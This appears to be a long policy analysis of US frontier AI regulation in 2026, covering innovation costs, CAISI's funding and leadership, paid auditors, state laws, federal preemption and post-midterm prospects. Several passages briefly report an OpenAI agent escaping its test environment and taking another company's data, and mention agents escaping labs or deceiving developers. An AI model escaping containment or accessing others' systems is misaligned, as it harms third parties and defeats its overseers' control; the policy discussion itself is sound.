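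Abiri also draws on the law professor Anu Bradford, who attributes Europe's lag in technology mainly to shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour markets. This is compatible with the GDPR studies, because a law can reduce investment in Europe without being the main reason Europe is behind.

Developing more advanced AI first could make the country safer if it used the lead to repair its own software before an enemy could attack it. Project Glasswing gave American companies some of that advantage. Abiri replies that developers in a hurry also create tools that enemies can steal or copy, and may end up with systems that nobody controls. OpenAI lost control of its agent in July, which makes the worry about control more concrete.

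How much a rule slows innovation depends on what it requires. Better protection for model weights may slow a developer slightly, but it also makes it harder for China to steal the model. Isolating hacking tests from the internet slows development little and prevents accidents. A nine-month review of every model is much harder to justify on these grounds. Abiri is right that the race with China is a poor argument against all regulation, but goes too far in calling each of its three premises false. The first is uncertain, and the other two are true of some rules.

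### How rules can help innovation

Rules may increase trust. A hospital that can't judge a model's safety for itself may be more willing to buy it if an independent body has checked the developer. This is plausible, but the evidence Abiri offers comes mostly from other industries:

- British financial firms that tested products under a regulator's supervision, in a "regulatory sandbox", raised about 15% more funding. This supports cooperation between firms and regulators, but it is weaker evidence for new duties, since a sandbox makes it easier to try out a product.
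- In a survey of institutional investors, 57% said that clear regulation was the main thing that would help the market grow. The market in question was digital assets, such as cryptocurrencies.
- The median time the Food and Drug Administration took to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months before 1992 to 9.9 months between 2012 and 2022. The improvement followed a law that let the agency charge companies fees and hire more reviewers. It shows that a well-funded regulator can be quick, but not that drug companies would be slower without one.

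The case for a single national standard is stronger, because companies ask for one. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI*, Londono (2026) writes for the libertarian Cato Institute that a federal framework could benefit consumers and industry, but only if it replaces the patchwork of state rules. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint proposes what Khan calls "reverse federalism", which would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. A company may want one rule because it expects that rule to be weak, but writing one report instead of several also saves it work. How much work it saves depends on how much the state laws differ.

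Clear rules could also prevent sudden interventions. If the company with $50 billion in revenue had to withdraw its new model for 18 days, as Anthropic had to do with two models in June, it would lose about $123 million, more than two years of the compliance budget assumed for a very large developer. But the FRONTIER Act could prevent such interventions only if officials could not avoid its procedure by citing espionage instead of catastrophe.

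Better evidence would not be hard to collect. Companies could report how much they spend on audits and how long audits delay each release. Researchers could also compare developers just above the thresholds with those just below, although there would be very few of either. According to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the bill would have the Government Accountability Office report every year on the IVO market and the verifiers' independence. The summary does not mention prices or delays, but Congress could add a sentence to the bill requiring the report to cover them.

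## Who can enforce the rules, and what is left to the states?

A rule against catastrophic risk works only if somebody can tell whether companies are following it. For weapons and cyberattacks, the federal government is the obvious choice to do the checking. Its scientists know classified details of how pathogens and warheads work, and its intelligence agencies know which foreign hackers are attacking American networks. A tester without that knowledge may not be able to tell whether a model's answer is a real step toward a weapon or only sounds like one. The effects of a model also cross state lines. A developer in California sells the same model in all 50 states, and an AI agent that escapes from its laboratory could attack a company in Ohio.

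The White House reasons similarly. In recommendations to Congress quoted in Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, it calls AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with implications for foreign policy and national security. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children, but could not regulate how companies develop models.

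This argument is strong for weapons tests but weaker for everything else. Checking whether a company published its safety framework on time, for example, doesn't require a security clearance. The argument also depends on the federal government having enough people to do the work.

### CAISI's capacity

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The new name follows Trump's preference for the term "super intelligence", but this year's main bills use the old one. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story.

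If a specialist costs $400,000 a year, CAISI's entire $10 million budget would pay for 25 and leave nothing for computing power. The British budget would pay for about 200. A company that just meets the FRONTIER Act's top spending test spends $10 million on AI in a little over a day.

CAISI has also struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 the government hired one and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, took part in the June talks about restoring access to Anthropic's models, then resigned in July after three months in the job. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that Arvind Raman, who runs CAISI's parent institute, became acting head. The centre still had no permanent director in November.

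CAISI has access to the most important models. CSIS reports that CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI this year to its existing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, so that it can test their models before release. It did the extra testing of GPT-5.6 in about two weeks, so a small team can evidently do useful work on one model at a time. But the agreements are voluntary, and a staff of 25 could not examine several companies' models at once while also inspecting their laboratories.

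Britain's institute can't compel developers to hand over models either. Its advantages are its funding and its freedom to pay specialists well, and Congress could match both.

CAISI has become less open as well. In August, members of Congress began asking why it had suddenly stopped publishing reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear officials could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, but without published results, outsiders can't tell whether politics has affected the tests.

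On June 25 the House Science Committee advanced a bill from Jay Obernolte that would put CAISI into law and authorize funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The Great American AI Act draft included $100 million a year, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). That would have exceeded the British institute's budget, but the FRONTIER Act dropped the funding.

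Fees on AI developers could fund the regulator. If the five or so largest developers split $100 million a year equally, each would pay about $20 million, or at most 0.6% of its AI spending. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates. Congress would need to set the fees by formula so that officials couldn't raise or lower them for a particular company.

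### Auditors whom the companies pay

Private auditors could supply some of the missing staff, because they can offer salaries closer to those at AI companies. The FRONTIER Act relies on them heavily, but would let each of the largest developers choose and pay its own IVO. With about five possible clients in the country, an IVO could not easily afford to lose one. It could keep a client happy without lying, by choosing easier tests or accepting a doubtful explanation.

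An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat measured the effect of this kind of conflict. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were above it. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, who published their results in 2013, worked with the state regulator to change the system for a randomly chosen group of plants. The regulator assigned the auditors at random, a central fund paid them a fixed fee, and a separate team repeated some of their measurements. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution.

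The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much random assignment achieved alone. Measuring smoke twice is also much easier than deciding whether a model's safeguards are good enough. If anything, that makes the conflict worse in AI, because a lenient judgement is harder to expose.

The FRONTIER Act's main safeguard is licensing. The text published by the U.S. House of Representatives requires an IVO to show that it is independent of the AI industry, disclose its funding sources and check its staff and leaders for conflicts of interest. It must also submit a testing plan that the under secretary finds adequate.

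The under secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had found the weakness and recommended an adequate fix, and that the developer had failed to make it. This gives the IVO a good reason to record the weaknesses it finds. But the threat of revocation works only if the failure is discovered, and if only two or three firms hold licences, officials may hesitate to put one out of business.

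The bill's simpler rule for the annual auditors of large developers forbids an auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other. This is sensible, but many people who understand frontier safety have worked for these companies and may still own shares in them.

Congress could copy Gujarat more closely by having companies pay into a common fund and having the government assign each of them a licensed verifier for a few years. ARI's blueprint does this in part, by having the government assign a second verifier. Assignment would weaken the competition that supporters of IVOs hope will improve methods. If officials chose the verifiers, they could also send the harshest one to a company they disliked, so it would be better to draw lots.

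An independent auditor also needs guaranteed access, because a company that hides evidence can mislead even an honest auditor. The FRONTIER Act would let an IVO see unredacted records at any time. METR had no such right because it was working at Anthropic's invitation.

### A regulator modelled on FINRA

Another way to use private expertise would be the regulator that the administration was considering in July 2026, which Lau and colleagues also mention. Officials would have modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit organisation that nearly every firm selling securities to the American public must join. FINRA writes rules for its members, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. Members' fees pay for much of its work. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves its rules and hears appeals.

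An AI version of FINRA could hire quickly, pay well and avoid relying on Congress for money every year. It would also be more independent than an auditor hired by a single company. But FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it depends little on any one of them. An AI regulator with five members that shared its costs equally would get a fifth of its budget from each, and the five might easily agree that a costly rule was unnecessary.

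Such a body would also need a capable agency to supervise it. In 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage before the commission reviewed the decision, because a private organisation probably can't hold that much government power unsupervised. The administration would need Congress to make membership compulsory, and officials who understood the models well enough to overrule the private regulator. In September it settled for the voluntary accord instead.

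### What three states already require

California, New York and Illinois passed their own frontier AI laws while Congress debated. All three laws define a frontier model by the same threshold as the federal bills, 10²⁶ operations. The table draws on comparisons by CSIS and the Future of Privacy Forum.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Signed** | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
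| **Coverage** | Frontier developers, with more duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Much the same | Much the same |
| **Published documents** | Safety framework and a report on each new model | Much the same | Much the same |
| **Incident reports** | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| **Whistleblower protection** | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Outside audit** | Optional, but the company must disclose whether it used one | Optional, with the same disclosure | Compulsory for large developers |
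| **Maximum fine** | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation |

The state laws might not count an escape like that of OpenAI's agent, which broke out of its test environment and took another company's data but hurt nobody, as a loss of control that the developer must report. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the laws' definitions of a critical safety incident generally require actual harm, such as death or injury, whereas the June federal draft did not. The state laws do cover some cases in which a model deceives its developer, so a lawyer could argue either side. States could fix this quickly by requiring developers to report any escape that reaches someone else's computers.

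The fines are small too. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in $3 million in about half an hour. But fines for several violations could add up, because the state laws, unlike the federal draft, don't clearly limit the total for one day.

States have had little time to enforce their laws. California's took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. The first prominent complaint under California's law came in February 2026, when a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI disputed this. The disagreement was over the meaning of a framework that OpenAI had written, so a state that wants to win such cases may need to set some standards itself.

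Illinois requires audits. New York and California both considered requiring outside checks but dropped the idea before their bills became law. Virginia has ordered a study of how a state might license independent verification organizations (IVOs). These differences will produce evidence that Congress doesn't have, such as what an audit costs and whether it finds problems.

### Executive Order 14365

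The Trump administration regards state AI laws mainly as an obstacle. Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025, created a task force to challenge them in court and proposed withholding some federal funds from states with "onerous" ones.

A president can't repeal a state law by executive order. The task force has to persuade judges that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal law, and Congress has passed no frontier AI statute that SB 53 could conflict with. The federal government could argue that California is burdening interstate commerce. But in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge to a California law on pork, although most of the farmers it affected were in other states. A law that treats Californian and out-of-state developers alike has a good chance of surviving. Withholding federal money may be more effective, because a governor might give up a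 law to keep a grant, but that also requires authorization from Congress.

In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement suggesting that companies that followed Colorado's AI discrimination law might break federal rules on deceptive practices. That dispute is about bias, and the argument would be hard to extend to a law on pathogens or stolen model weights.

Congress could override state laws directly, but it has been reluctant to do so without setting federal rules in their place. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Supporters had already offered to shorten it to five years.

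### Should federal law replace state law or set a minimum?

The three-year preemption clause in the draft Great American AI Act would have reached well beyond catastrophic risk. According to a Q&A from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026), it would have overridden a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarks. It was also unclear which state rules the clause would override, because a rule on how a chatbot treats children might require its developer to train the model differently.

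The July version of the FRONTIER Act was narrower and would have displaced only "new substantive obligations" concerning catastrophic risk. A summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the clause's targets, although the word "new" might seem to spare laws already in force. States could still have enforced the federal rules, because any state attorney general could have opted in to receive companies' reports and sue for the same fines.

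The best argument for replacing state law is that a developer can't sensibly train a separate model for each state. If states may go further than Congress, the strictest large state sets the rule for the whole country, and people elsewhere have no vote on it. For example, a state could require a safeguard that cyber defenders in another state find harmful. Sending reports to many governments also creates a security risk, because every office that holds details of a stolen model or an unpatched flaw is another place from which a foreign spy can steal them.

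The complaint that state laws form a "patchwork" is weaker, at least for now, because a company that reports every incident within 24 hours meets the deadlines in all three states. A company that publishes a good framework and commissions an audit probably meets most of their other requirements. The duplicated paperwork is a nuisance, but a single national form could remove it without removing the states' laws.

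The best argument for a federal minimum is that the federal government may not enforce its own rules. If Congress replaced the state laws, and the new under secretary had no budget or the president didn't want to use the law, nobody would check whether companies complied. Under a federal minimum, states could still enforce their own laws. They could also act on a problem years before Congress does, as they did on frontier AI.

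American law has used both exclusive federal control and authority shared with the states. The federal government has sole charge of nuclear safety, but Congress created a commission to regulate it that now has more than 2,000 staff. For car pollution, Congress set national standards and let California seek permission to set stricter ones. California's rules often spread to the rest of the market, which supporters consider the system's great success and critics consider its main fault.

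Federal and state governments could also divide the work by the knowledge it requires. The federal government should decide whether to restrict a release because of classified weapons tests, since states can't see the evidence. States can judge whether a company published its framework, had an audit or punished a whistleblower, and a stricter state rule on those subjects does little harm to national security. LawAI, the institute where Charlie Bullock works, took a compatible position on the June draft. It opposed passing the draft as written but thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step".

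If Congress does displace a state duty, it should wait until the federal version is working, as AVERI asked. Otherwise, Illinois's audit requirement could disappear well before the first IVO starts work.

### Enforcement as reward or punishment

Several people in this debate worry that officials will use any strong power over AI to help friends and hurt critics. After its dispute with the government in February, Anthropic had some reason to suspect that officials had used the June controls this way, but it could not easily check without published reasons or a hearing.

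The FRONTIER Act's rules for emergency orders address much of this. Officials must state their reasons in written findings, and changing those reasons later would look bad in court. The orders also expire, so officials can't use an indefinite suspension as leverage in another dispute. The espionage loophole would weaken both safeguards.

These safeguards protect a company against unfair punishment but do much less to prevent favouritism, because an official who ignores danger at a friendly company issues no order for anyone to challenge. Congress could require the secretary to explain in writing any decision not to act on an IVO's warning. Publishing test results would also help, since a rival or journalist could ask why two similar models got different treatment. State attorneys general are another check on a federal government that won't enforce its own law. Some would have political motives,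 but a company could defend itself in court.

The under secretary's position is a weak point because, under the July text, the commerce secretary alone would appoint this official, without a Senate vote. Requiring Senate confirmation would at least make the nominee answer questions in public. Congress might prefer a bipartisan commission, but since 2020 the Supreme Court has narrowed Congress's power to protect agency heads from dismissal. Clear rules, published reasons and access to a judge are therefore safer protections than an official's independence.

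### Prospects in the next Congress

Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms, taking at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts from Republicans (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). The result makes it much less likely that Congress will cancel state AI laws outright. Rijo (2026), in *Democrats win Congress*, thinks it upended Republican plans to do so. Republicans keep control until January 3 and could still try to attach preemption to a must-pass bill, but the Senate's 99 to 1 vote against an earlier attempt suggests this would be difficult.

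The day after the election, Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, predicted that Congress would pass something stronger than the FRONTIER Act in the first few months of 2027. He expected tough safety standards, compulsory testing and approval for the most powerful models, and narrower preemption. He thought Democrats might hold 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 House seats, in which case they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require.

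Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that Trump could still veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of those voting in each chamber. If Democrats won Hashim's highest seat totals and every member voted, they would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. An override is therefore unlikely, and a bill will probably need the president's support or a place in a package that he doesn't want to veto.

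Hashim thinks Trump might sign, because the defeat could discredit his advisers and AI companies are softening their opposition to regulation. This is possible, since Trump's position on AI safety already shifted quickly in September. But a law that lets officials approve models is a much bigger step than a voluntary accord, and a few months is very little time for a Congress that has not yet agreed on who would run the tests.

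Bracy (2026), in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*, notes that Democrats will control the committees and the power to issue subpoenas. Without the president's signature, they could make officials explain why CAISI stopped publishing and whom its staff now report to. They could also push for more CAISI funding in the annual spending bills, which are harder for a president to veto than a law about AI alone. Raising its budget to Britain's level would take about $70 million a year.
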